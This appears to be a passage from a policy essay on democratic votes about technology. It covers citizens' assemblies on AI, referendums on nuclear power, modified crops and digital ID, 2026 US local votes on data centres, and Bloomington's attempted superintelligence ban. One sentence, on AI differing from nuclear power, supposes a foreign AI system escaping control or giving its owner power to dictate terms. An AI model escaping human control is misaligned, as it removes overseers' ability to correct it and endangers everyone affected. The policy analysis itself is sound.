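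A global assembly is at least possible to organise. In 2021, a group of researchers and campaigners selected 100 people from around the world by lottery for an online assembly on climate change, which presented its conclusions at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Governments largely ignored the assembly. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing its plans in 2026, is trying to win a formal role for community assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance, which might make their conclusions harder to ignore.

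In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a faster alternative if time is short. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a global constitution for AI within months. People would then revise the draft in live online discussions. Finally, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would send their results to a global assembly with the power to replace the earlier text. Anthropic showed that the first stage is technically feasible when its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week.

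Landemore recognises that a document based on chatbot users' views would have limited legitimacy, and cites an *Economist* investigation which found that leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This is not very reassuring for a technology that might be impossible to recall, since the people left out of the first draft may not get a chance to correct it. Because the companies would be running a consultation about their own power, Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final stage. She accepts that the result would have moral weight but would not be legally binding.

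### Lafont's objection to deferring to an assembly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that citizens' assemblies may reach good conclusions but denies that this entitles them to decide for everyone else. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that an assembly is meant to change its members' minds, so by the end their views may no longer resemble the public's. If their decision took effect, everyone else would have to obey it without having followed the reasoning behind it, which Lafont calls "blind deference".

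Suppose a global assembly voted by 60% to 40% to slow AI development. A nurse in Lagos who wanted faster progress in medicine could not know whether she would have joined the 60% or stayed with the 40% had she taken part. Knowing that the assembly included people of her age, sex and nationality would not tell her, because some of them would have been on each side. She also could not vote the members out. A smaller problem is sampling error. An assembly of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a second assembly chosen and informed in the same way might not produce the same narrow majority.

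One reply is that citizens already defer to members of parliament, most of whom they have never met. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that people chosen by lot can represent the public as legitimately as elected politicians, because everyone has an equal chance of selection and the membership changes regularly. Lafont can answer that elections give the public some control over politicians who ignore it, while a one-in-several-million chance of serving on an assembly gives a person almost none.

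Another reply is that deference need not be blind. Mark Warren and John Gastil argue that voters can use an assembly as a trusted source of information, much as they use other endorsements. Its members have no product to sell or election to win, and they publish their reasons and the number who disagreed. A voter who follows their advice knows less than they do, but has better grounds for trust than one who follows a campaign advertisement. Lafont's objection would apply equally to the Californians who took their cue from the insurers, and few people would say those voters had given up their right to decide.

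Both replies are much stronger if the assembly only advises and the public votes afterwards, as in Ireland and Oregon, because voters who distrust the members can ignore their advice. Lafont herself supports assemblies that help the public to reach its own opinion, or that draw attention to a decision the public has not properly considered. On this view, a global assembly could prepare a question for national referendums, but it would not be allowed to set the pace of AI on its own authority.

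The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different criticism of the emphasis on assemblies. It recommends studying how AI affects the lasting publics through which people already influence politics, rather than concentrating on temporary groups chosen by lot. Trade unions, parties and campaign groups can continue to press for an assembly's recommendations after it has reported and dissolved, or expose a government that quietly drops them. If AI-generated supporters drowned out those organisations, even an excellent assembly might have little effect.

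Combining an assembly with a referendum also takes time. In Ireland, 18 months passed between the assembly's first weekend on abortion and the vote, even though the country had already debated the subject for decades. AI companies release several generations of models in that time, so any ban on deployment before a referendum would have to start before the assembly met.

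## What national votes on nuclear power, genetic engineering and digital identity achieved

Most of the national votes on technology below were held long enough ago to tell whether governments obeyed the results and for how long. The evidence also includes the Swedish, Bulgarian and Taiwanese votes on nuclear power.

| Vote | Proposal | Result | Turnout | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
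| Austria, Nov 1978 | Start the finished Zwentendorf reactor | 50.5% no | 64% | Binding | Reactor never started; ban still in force |
| Italy, Nov 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped nuclear power | 72–81% yes | 65% | Binding | All plants closed by 1990; new programme from 2008 |
| Switzerland, Sept 1990 | Ban new nuclear plants for ten years | 55% yes | 40% | Binding | Ban kept until it expired in 2000 |
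| Switzerland, Sept 1990 | Give up nuclear power | 53% no | 40% | Binding | Existing plants kept running |
| Switzerland, June 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals and the release of modified organisms | 67% no | 41% | Binding | Stricter gene technology law from 2004 |
| Switzerland, May 2003 | Close the nuclear plants; separately, renew the ban on new ones | 66% no; 58% no | 50% | Binding | Companies applied to build new plants in 2008 |
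| Switzerland, Nov 2005 | Ban the growing of modified crops for five years | 56% yes | 42% | Binding | Parliament extended the ban five times, now to 2030 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal the law permitting new nuclear plants | 94% yes | 55% | Binding | Programme ended; new law in Sept 2026 |
| Lithuania, Oct 2012 | Build a new nuclear plant | 65% no | 53% | Advisory | Project shelved |
| Switzerland, Nov 2016 | Close each reactor after 45 years | 54% no | 45% | Binding | No fixed closing dates |
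| Switzerland, May 2017 | Energy law that bans new nuclear plants | 58% yes | 43% | Binding | Vote on lifting the ban in Feb 2027 |
| Switzerland, March 2021 | Electronic identity issued by private companies | 64% no | 51% | Binding | Parliament redesigned the scheme |
| Kazakhstan, Oct 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 71% yes | 64% | Binding | Government chose a Russian builder in 2025 |
| Switzerland, Sept 2025 | Electronic identity issued by the state | 50.4% yes | 50% | Binding | State scheme approved |

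### Austria's finished reactor

Austrian utilities had already built the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when voters decided whether to switch it on. Both main parties supported the project when construction began in 1972, and serious opposition appeared only in the mid-1970s. In 1976 the government organised public debates to calm people's fears. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* describes how critics filled the halls and gained national news coverage for their campaign.

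Chancellor Bruno Kreisky's Social Democrats had a majority in parliament and could have started the plant alone. But the conservative People's Party withdrew its support in the summer of 1978, saying safety questions remained open, and Kreisky did not want his party to take sole responsibility, so he turned to a referendum. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* lists it as the first since the Second Republic was founded in 1945. Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020), a small town's record of its referendum results, shows that the ballot asked whether parliament's law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy should take effect, and named the Zwentendorf plant in brackets. Pregarten voted no by 804 to 800.

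The national result was almost as close. The no side won by 29,469 votes out of nearly 3.2 million, so the reactor would have started if one no voter in 109 had voted yes. In Vorarlberg, the province farthest from Zwentendorf, 84% voted no, while 55% of voters in Vienna, close to the reactor, voted yes. Without Vorarlberg's votes, the yes side would have won. Bayer attributes the province's result largely to earlier protests there against a plant planned just across the Swiss border, more than 400 kilometres from Zwentendorf.

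Parliament unanimously banned nuclear power that December, but polls in the early 1980s showed growing support for starting the plant. In March 1985 the Social Democrats asked parliament to call a second referendum. Members voted 91 to 90 in favour, far short of the two-thirds majority required. The Chernobyl disaster followed 13 months later, and within days leading politicians from both main parties had abandoned the project. Parliament wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. By then the plant had cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly €1 billion, without producing any electricity for sale.

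Bayer concludes that Austria's consensus against nuclear power came mainly from the parties after Chernobyl, and much less from the referendum or the protest movement. The polls support this, but the 1978 referendum had also led both main parties to accept that only another referendum could reverse the result. Without that understanding, a government might well have started the reactor before Chernobyl.

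### Italy's two rejections

Italian campaigners can only force votes on repealing existing laws, so in 1987 they chose three rules that helped the nuclear industry. The first let a committee of ministers choose a plant's site if local authorities failed to decide in time. The second provided payments to municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants. The third let the state electricity company, ENEL, take part in nuclear projects abroad. Large majorities voted to repeal all three.

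In *Il referendum sull'energia nucleare*, a briefing for the Italian Senate, Buonomo and Bonanni (2011) point out that the referendum result did not legally prevent Italy from continuing with nuclear power. One prime minister planned to continue within the new limits, and his successor wanted to stop only some plants. In December 1987 the lower house called for a five-year halt to new construction, and in June 1990 it voted to close the last two plants permanently. Governments probably read the voters' intention correctly, but a government that wanted to keep its reactors could have done so and still complied with the result.

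Silvio Berlusconi's government revived nuclear power in 2008, and opponents again collected signatures. The Constitutional Court cleared their referendum in January 2011, two months before an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The government then repealed most of its programme, and Berlusconi said openly that he wanted to avoid a vote until public opinion calmed down. Judges let the vote go ahead on the replacement law, which parliament had adopted less than three weeks before polling day (the Consiglio regionale del Piemonte reproduces the question).

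According to official figures in the Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali's *Referendum popolari*, 25.6 million people voted for repeal, or 50.9% of all electors, including Italians abroad. Supporters of nuclear power therefore could not have defeated the proposal by staying at home, the tactic that opponents of embryo research had used successfully in 2005.

Italy is again trying to return to nuclear power, and on 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval to a nuclear law by 81 votes to 51, with seven abstentions. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) reports that the law gives the government a year to write detailed rules, but does not authorise any plants or name any sites. The environment minister hopes for the first plants to open in 2033 or 2034. Il Post's *Il parlamento ha approvato una legge delega sul nucleare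 per installare reattori* (2026) reports that the law allows only small modular reactors, whereas Pagella Politica reports that the government will decide which types to permit. The law also provides compensation for areas that host plants, although 80% of voters chose to abolish such payments in 1987.

Parliament did not need another referendum to do this. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* concludes that the law does not violate the constitution but the earlier votes still matter. In 2012 the Constitutional Court struck down a law that restored other rules only months after voters had repealed them in June 2011. The court allowed parliament to legislate again once political or factual circumstances had changed, but did not say how long that would take. Opponents might not leave the decision to parliament. In June, the former environment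 minister Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio called for a new referendum, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026).

### Switzerland's repeated votes on nuclear power

In September 1990, Swiss voters banned new nuclear plants for ten years but voted on the same day against phasing out the existing ones. The ban had little effect at first because developers had already abandoned the most disputed project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel. In 2003, voters declined to renew the ban and voted two to one against closing the existing plants faster. In 2016, they rejected a 45-year limit on each reactor's life, which would have closed three of the country's five reactors within a year.

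The energy law that Swiss voters accepted in 2017 banned new nuclear plants without setting a closing date for old ones. It also subsidized renewable energy and included measures to save electricity, so nobody can tell how many of the 58% who supported it wanted the ban. The law's position on nuclear power was still consistent with earlier votes. Most voters wanted no new reactors for the time being, but did not want to close working ones early.

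Parliament voted in June 2026 to allow new plants again, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents began collecting signatures almost immediately. They argue that new reactors would cost billions and hold back renewable energy, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative challenges return to nuclear power* (2026). Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026) reports that they submitted 78,922 valid signatures, when 50,000 were required. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* reports that the vote will be held on 28 February 2027, and that the Social Democrats, Greens and Liberal Greens oppose lifting the ban while the People's Party and Radical-Liberals support it.

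The law began as parliament's answer to a citizens' initiative called "Stop the Blackout". SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen* reports that the sponsors have conditionally withdrawn the initiative. Under Swiss rules, the initiative returns to the ballot if voters reject parliament's law. That would give supporters of nuclear power a second chance, but the initiative would need a majority of cantons as well as voters.

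Even a yes vote in February would not approve any particular plant. Since 2005, Swiss law has let opponents demand a referendum on parliament's approval of each new nuclear site licence. A country could do the same for a few exceptional AI systems, voting first on whether developers may apply for licences and later on any licence that provokes enough opposition.

### Lithuania and Kazakhstan

In October 2012 Lithuanians voted on a nuclear plant that the Japanese company Hitachi would have built at Visaginas for roughly €5 billion. It would have replaced the Soviet-built plant at Ignalina, which once supplied most of the country's electricity and which the European Union had made Lithuania close. In a 2008 referendum about nine in ten voters had supported keeping Ignalina open, but turnout fell just short of the required half. In 2012 nearly two thirds voted against the replacement. A voter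 could consistently want to keep a plant that was already paid for and oppose paying for a new one.

The 2012 result was advisory, but the parties that won that day's general election were much less committed to the project, and the government eventually shelved it. The vote may have ended the project, but it was already failing. Poland had withdrawn in December 2011, and Lithuania still needed money from Latvia and Estonia.

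Kazakhstan's referendum in October 2024 asked only whether people agreed with building a nuclear plant. The question did not name the builder, although many Kazakhs feared that choosing Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, would make the country more dependent on Moscow. Nuclear power was also a painful subject because the Soviet army had tested more than 450 nuclear devices at Semipalatinsk, in the country's north-east. After the vote, the government chose Rosatom to lead construction beside Lake Balkhash.

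Before the vote, Kazakhstan's authorities refused permission for protests and detained activists, while state media promoted the nuclear plant. Official turnout was only about a quarter in Almaty, the largest city. Most Kazakhs may well have wanted the plant, since the country was short of electricity, but the result is poor evidence of that. Opponents had no fair chance to change people's minds, and no independent institution could have forced the government to accept a no. A government that held this kind of vote on AI would gain an official majority, but that majority would lack authority because voters had not been free to judge the question.

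### Modified crops and electronic identity cards

In the 1990s, Swiss campaigners proposed banning genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on plants and animals. Researchers feared for their laboratories and marched against the initiative, and drug companies paid for a large campaign against it. Two thirds of voters rejected it in 1998. Parliament had promised stricter rules, and its gene technology law came into force in 2004.

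A much narrower proposal succeeded a year later. It banned the commercial growing of modified crops for five years but did not restrict medical research. During the ban, the government funded a national research programme on the crops' risks and benefits. In 2012 the researchers reported finding no harm to health or the environment, but little economic benefit for Swiss farmers. Parliament kept extending the ban anyway, and it is now due to last 25 years in total.

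Voters never approved those extensions, although opponents could have tried to force a referendum on them. The most likely reason the ban lasted so long is that few people wanted it to end. Supermarkets did not expect customers to buy modified food, and many farmers saw being free of modified crops as a selling point. A moratorium on AI "until more research" is done could also persist after reassuring results, or it could end much sooner because far more people would want the product.

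The Swiss votes on electronic identity led to a clearer improvement. Under the law that voters rejected in 2021, private companies would have issued the digital equivalent of an identity card under state supervision. Opponents objected mainly to giving banks and insurers a role in confirming who people were. Three days after the vote, all parliamentary groups called for a state-run scheme.

The new law made the government the issuer, kept the card voluntary and stored people's data on their own phones. Opponents still feared that companies would ask for identification more often and that the card might become compulsory in practice. Support rose by about 15 percentage points, just enough for the law to pass. The earlier rejection delayed the scheme by several years, but it gave parliament a specific objection to address. Revising the law worked because voters had mostly opposed the design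 rather than electronic identification itself. Having a public agency provide superintelligence would not reassure someone who thinks it will kill everyone.

### Obedience and reversal

Eight results in the table restricted a technology or blocked a scheme, and governments initially complied with all of them. Italy, Austria and Lithuania have opened no nuclear plants since voting against nuclear power, and Switzerland has opened none since 1984. Lithuania's government complied even though the vote was advisory. The Italian parliament went further in 1987 than the law required.

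Only Austria's vote clearly stopped a working project, because the Zwentendorf plant was complete and had its fuel. Italy's 2011 plans and Lithuania's proposed plant might have failed for lack of money anyway. Reactors elsewhere in Europe have had long delays and large cost increases, and governments can easily obey a vote against building a plant when investors are already hesitating.

A technology is harder to abandon once a country relies on it. Italy's reactors produced less than 5% of its electricity before the 1987 vote, and governments closed them within three years. Sweden came to depend far more on nuclear power and never completed its promised phase-out. Two countries cannot establish a rule, but the difference supports holding any vote on AI early, before a country depends on it.

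Reversals have usually come after a long delay. Italian governments returned to nuclear power 21 years after the first rejection and 15 years after the second. Swiss legislators acted nine years after the 2017 vote, but the public will make the final decision. A later parliament can reasonably reconsider a technology when reactors, energy prices or the climate have changed. It is still better to ask voters again when the country can easily do so, because people may otherwise conclude that their representatives consult them only until they get the answer they want.

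### Voting after an accident

Italy's two rejections came 18 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima, so fear of a recent accident is an obvious explanation. The newspaper Blitz Quotidiano wrote in 2011 that the nuclear question had probably brought more voters to the polls than any other. Switzerland offers a better test because it also voted on similar proposals in calmer years. Support for giving up nuclear power there was 47% four years after Chernobyl, 34% in 2003, and 46% five years after Fukushima.

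A drop of about 13 points in the quiet period fits the idea that accidents affect votes and that their effect fades. But the drop may also reflect differences between the proposals, since the 2003 one would have closed some plants within about two years. Opposition was also strong before the worst accidents. In February 1979, more than a month before the accident at Three Mile Island, nearly 49% of Swiss voters supported giving people near a planned plant a veto over it. Austria rejected the Zwentendorf plant before any of the three accidents.

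Governments that faced no referendum reacted to Fukushima just as quickly. In February 2011, about 51% of voters in the canton of Bern approved a new reactor at Mühleberg in an advisory vote. Twenty-nine days later, after Fukushima, the Swiss government suspended all applications for new plants. Germany, which holds no national referendums on such questions, temporarily shut its oldest reactors the same week. Accidents therefore seem to distort decisions about technology whether or not there is a vote, and referendums may be worse only because they fix a decision on a particular day.

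Some of the reaction was also reasonable. Fukushima showed that a rich country with excellent engineers could lose control of three reactors at once, which voters could not have known from its previous safety record. But people may treat one dramatic event as more informative than it is. The law could allow a short postponement of a vote on AI after a major incident so that investigators could report first. An independent body would have to make that decision, because a government in Berlusconi's position would always have a reason to delay the vote.

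### Voting on the government

Voters may use a referendum to punish politicians. Before the Zwentendorf vote, Kreisky said he would not rule out resigning if he lost. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö), describes how members of the People's Party then campaigned especially hard against the plant. The result was so close that a very small number of people voting against Kreisky rather than the plant could have decided it.

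The evidence for that story is weaker than its popularity suggests. Bayer thinks it mattered more that the People's Party did not call on its many pro-nuclear supporters to vote yes, and many people in its strongholds stayed at home. The anti-nuclear group PLAGE cites a later survey in which opponents of the plant were more likely to abstain than supporters. Many of these opponents were Social Democrats who did not want to vote against their party. Kreisky's remark may therefore have reduced the vote on both sides. Many Austrians evidently judged him separately from the reactor. He stayed in office, and in May 1979 his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever.

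Opinion on nuclear power is harder to separate from opinion of the government in Italy's 2011 vote. The same ballot included two questions on water services and one on a law that helped Berlusconi and his ministers avoid appearing in court. All four proposals won between 94% and 96% of the vote, with almost identical turnout. Di Virgilio, in *Elezioni in Italia*, describes the results as not free of ambiguity. Many people probably turned out to oppose Berlusconi and voted yes on everything. But Italy's turnout rule gave government supporters good reason to stay at home, and their absence would also have produced lopsided results on every question.

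Lithuanians voted out their government and rejected its proposed nuclear plant on the same day. The governing parties won about a quarter of the vote, but 35% of voters supported the plant, so some people who voted against the government supported its project. Governments can help voters judge a proposal separately from the government by holding votes on a regular timetable and making clear that ministers will stay whatever the result. Switzerland does both, and its voters routinely reject government proposals without expecting anyone to resign.

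### Costs that moved elsewhere

Austria still needed electricity after voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and it built a coal-fired plant nearby at Dürnrohr, which burned coal until 2019. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, mainly through air pollution, and some of the victims of Austrian coal would have lived in neighbouring countries. The vote protected Austrians from a small chance of a serious accident, but it may therefore have increased the number of deaths.

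The charge that a vote against nuclear power shifts its burdens abroad is only partly fair to Italy. Since the 1987 vote, Italy has bought a large share of its electricity from abroad, much of it from France, where most electricity is nuclear. Italians therefore use nuclear power while the French live beside the reactors and deal with the waste. But Italy was already a large importer before 1987, and the reactors it closed were small. The Swiss ban of 2017 has probably shifted little of the burden so far, because a plant approved that year is unlikely to have been running by now.

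Lithuania's refusal did not keep a new reactor away either. In 2020 Belarus opened a Rosatom-built plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. The referendum was not to blame, since Belarus had chosen the site years earlier, but Lithuanians had no vote on the plant and their regulator could not inspect or close it.

### Differences between these technologies and AI

A government can obey a vote against a nuclear plant by withholding its licence. An AI company could train a model in another country and offer it over the internet, so the state would have to work continually to enforce a refusal. A ban on genetically modified crops falls between the two, because seeds can spread but inspectors can test a field.

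The countries that refused nuclear power could also wait without losing much. Others kept developing reactors, so Italy can now choose from newer designs and learn from decades of foreign experience. A country that waited on AI could also learn from other countries' mistakes if the harm stayed within their borders. It would not have that chance if another country's system escaped control or gave its owner enough power to dictate terms to everyone else.

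Voters on nuclear power could consult a safety record, but a good record over a few decades is weak evidence about disasters that might happen once in a generation. During the Austrian debate of March 1985, the Social Democratic legislator Franz Köck argued that more than 350 nuclear plants were running around the world and nothing catastrophic had happened. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. A new kind of AI system would have a much shorter record than nuclear power had in 1985.

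Finally, all these countries survived any mistakes they made. If Austria was wrong to reject its reactor, it lost money and burned more coal. Switzerland could still close its reactors if keeping them proved to be a mistake. Governments could change their nuclear policies even after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The Swiss method of voting, observing the results and voting again would suit only those AI systems that a country could still withdraw.

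## The 2026 local votes on data centres and the limits of a vote's reach

Swiss voters can keep reconsidering nuclear power because nobody can build a reactor in their country without a licence. American towns have similar control over data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI, because they decide how land is used. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). These are the closest thing so far to mass votes on AI, although they were about buildings rather than any particular AI system.

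### Bans, conditions and advisory questions

Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes. That limit allows a hospital's or a local bank's computers but excludes the largest AI sites, which need hundreds of megawatts. Proposals elsewhere varied widely.

| Place | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
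| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts | Approved |
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Ban data centres outright | Approved |
| Illinois, seven measures | Moratoriums, restrictions, and advisory questions on allowing or supporting data centres | All went against data centres |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Allow data centres in the Eldorado Valley | Rejected |
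| One community in New Jersey | Support data centres (advisory) | Rejected |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Require voter approval for large projects on one site | Approved |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres | Rejected |

Some reports overstated what the votes did. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned data centres or halted planned ones. But advisory votes cannot halt projects, and voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, only gave themselves the right to vote later. Trapnell describes the Janesville measure as covering any development above $450 million, but Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows that it applies only to the undeveloped site of a former car plant.

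Harwood, the exception, is a town of fewer than a thousand people. Applied Digital had begun building a $3 billion data centre there in 2025, so residents may have thought it was too late for extra reviews or wanted the tax revenue. Their vote against the reviews does not necessarily mean they wanted another data centre.

The overall tally of 40 to 1 probably exaggerates Americans' hostility to data centres. According to Mahoney, citizens started more than half of the measures, and people organise petitions where opposition is already strong. Residents who were happy with their town's data centre had little reason to seek a vote. In Ohio, however, opposition seems to extend well beyond the places that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

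### Port Washington's late vote

Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted in April 2026 on a measure about tax incremental districts, after construction of a data centre had begun. In these districts, a city uses the extra property tax from a new development to pay for the roads and pipes that serve it. The measure passed with 66% of the vote, 2,710 to 1,371. The city must now get voters' approval before it creates a district whose property is worth at least $10 million or whose projects would cost more than $10 million.

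Opponents had started the campaign because Vantage Data Centers was building a roughly $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. But the city had already created the tax district for that campus, so the new rule gave voters a veto only over later projects. The threshold is low enough to include an ordinary housing scheme that nobody had objected to.

Austrian voters could stop a finished reactor because it could not start unless the law on their ballot passed. In Port Washington, the city had made the key decision before the vote. A vote on an AI model would also come too late if the new rule covered only future releases.

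### Power bills, land and AI itself

Voters' stated worries were mostly local. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. Mahoney also connects the votes to a longer struggle over where companies put polluting facilities, including protests by Black-led groups in Memphis against a site run by Elon Musk's xAI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure as a concern.

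The wording of the measures also points to local concerns. Ohio's 25-megawatt limits apply equally to data centres that stream films and those that train advanced AI models, and Janesville's rule would apply to a car factory. Pushing a data centre into the next county would help someone worried about noise far more than someone worried about superintelligence. But a large data centre can raise electricity prices across a whole grid, so an Ohioan might support a statewide ban without having any opinion about AI.

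Some voters were probably thinking about AI as well. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, fewer respondents supported banning local data centres when the alternative included guardrails. If respondents thought guardrails meant rules about AI, many of them cared about more than water and noise. But some may have thought they meant limits on water and noise, so the polling is inconclusive.

The votes had little immediate effect on how much computing power AI companies can build. Ohio has more than 2,000 municipalities and townships, so its 21 votes covered at most about 1% of them. A developer refused by one town can approach another, and the state already has more than 200 data centres running. Refusals would slow the industry only if they spread so widely that the remaining sites were much more expensive or lacked electricity.

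### Attempts to ask whole states

A campaign called Ohio Residents for Responsible Development tried to put the 25-megawatt limit to a statewide vote as a constitutional amendment. The attorney general cleared the proposal on 26 March 2026, and Ballotpedia reports that organisers had until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures. They needed more than 4,200 a day. All the data centre measures on Ohio's ballots in November were local.

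In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, merged their rival California ballot proposals on chatbots and children. The merger let OpenAI help write a law that would regulate the company. An initiative for an ordinary law needed 546,651 valid signatures in California that year, and a company with enough money to collect them could decide what the whole state votes on.

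California also lets sponsors withdraw an initiative after it has qualified for the ballot. In June 2018, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a popular initiative on data privacy on the day the legislature passed a privacy law he could accept. The threat of a vote produced a law within days, without a campaign, and legislators could amend it later. AI campaigners could use the same tactic, but the public would then influence the law without authorising it.

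Many local petitions failed before anyone could vote on them. Ballotpedia describes several cases from early 2026. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Joplin, Missouri, organisers submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

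In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned for a referendum on a data centre ordinance they considered too weak. The council repealed the ordinance by four votes to two, which cancelled the referendum. Mayor Russell Whipple pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting, whereas waiting for a referendum would have suspended it for five months. The council had a practical reason to do this, since the city would have had no such rules during the suspension. But a right to challenge a law is worth little if the council can repeal the law and pass it again.

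### Bloomington's ban on superintelligence

The council of Bloomington, Indiana, went further than any of these towns by trying to ban an AI system directly. Residents did not vote on the ordinance, and Indiana gives them no general right to force a referendum on a city law.

Dave Rollo, the councilmember who sponsored the ban, proposed a resolution in 2023 calling for a moratorium on developing general AI until someone could guarantee that it was aligned with human values. He withdrew it after an hour of debate, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. A similar resolution passed 9–0 on 10 June 2026, according to the City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2026 resolution also asked officials at every level of government to learn about the danger. Resolutions of this kind state an opinion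 without requiring anyone to act.

The council's 4 November ban on distribution and deployment was meant to have legal force. WBIW reports that the city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor. Seven members voted for it and two were absent. Rollo intended it as a temporary measure while state and federal law did not cover the technology, and local leaders hoped that other cities would copy it. People mocked the ban (Sandweiss, 2026, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*), perhaps because no company seemed likely to launch a superintelligence in a university town in Indiana.

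Rollo said the ordinance did not apply to the AI that local companies and Indiana University were using. It covered systems that vastly outperform any human and can improve themselves, and the council had adopted amendments to protect ordinary users. Mayor Kerry Thomson was not satisfied and announced on 19 November that she would not sign it. Under Indiana law, a mayor vetoes an ordinance by leaving it unsigned for ten days.

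In her statement, printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), Thomson wrote that the risks deserved serious consideration and thanked the council for advancing a national conversation. But she also wrote, "Passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle," and asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that officials might have to monitor private digital activity, soon after Bloomington had strengthened its protections against government surveillance.

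The council could first override the veto at its meeting on 2 December. No news outlet appears to have reported an override by 5 December. Askins wrote that Rollo still hoped to agree on a version the mayor would sign.

A referendum would not have answered the mayor's objections. Even if 90% of residents had voted for the ban, the city would have had no way to find out whether someone in a rented flat was using a superintelligence over the internet. Indiana also generally caps the fine for a first violation of a city ordinance at $2,500, too little to deter a large AI company. Bloomington could more easily take the smaller step of promising not to buy such systems for its own departments, since it would need to check only its own contracts.

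### Higher law, courts and repeal

Even an enforceable local ban lasts only as long as higher authorities permit it, because a higher level of government can take a decision away from a lower one, which is called pre-emption. Indiana's legislature has done this often. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* gives minimum wages and some affordable housing policies as examples, and describes how legislators added a last-minute section to the state budget to void Bloomington's planned annexation of neighbouring land.

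A state can override a city's law (pre-emption) even if the city's voters approved it. In November 2014, about 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, chose to ban hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure. The following May, the state passed a law that prevented cities from banning it, and Denton's council repealed the ban in June.

Pre-emption can be democratic, because the Texas legislature also represents voters, and far more of them. Denton's residents had the stronger claim to decide about noise and fumes beside their homes, but people elsewhere had an interest in the state's energy supply. The argument for deciding at a higher level is stronger for an AI system whose effects cross every local border, but it also supports regulating the system at that level and doesn't justify leaving everyone without protection.

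Some cities pass laws in the hope that the state will later allow them. In 2023, officials in Indianapolis proposed gun restrictions that would take effect only if Indiana repealed its law against such local rules. According to WISH-TV's *Indy gun ordinance could face major legal challenges*, the mayor wanted to show legislators what the city would do if the state allowed it. A town could approve a similar conditional ban on superintelligence. The ban would have no immediate effect, but the town would avoid a hopeless court case and have a rule ready if the law changed.

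State votes face similar limits. In 1980, about three quarters of Washington state voters approved an initiative to keep out other states' radioactive waste. Federal courts struck it down, partly because the US Constitution limits a state's power to obstruct trade with other states. An initiative that stopped companies outside California from selling AI services to Californians might face the same objection, although courts usually give states more freedom to pass laws that treat local and outside companies alike.

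Congress could also override state AI laws directly. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Anzalone (2025), in *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes*, reported that the legal scholar Mark Bartholomew objected, saying that experience with social media showed the danger of hesitating. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. If a later Congress passed a similar provision, it could override laws passed by voters as well as legislatures.

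Legislators can sometimes repeal a voter-approved law. South Dakotans narrowly approved new limits on lobbying and campaign money in November 2016, and the legislature repealed them in early February 2017. Because the legislature declared the repeal an emergency, it took effect at once and opponents could not force a referendum.

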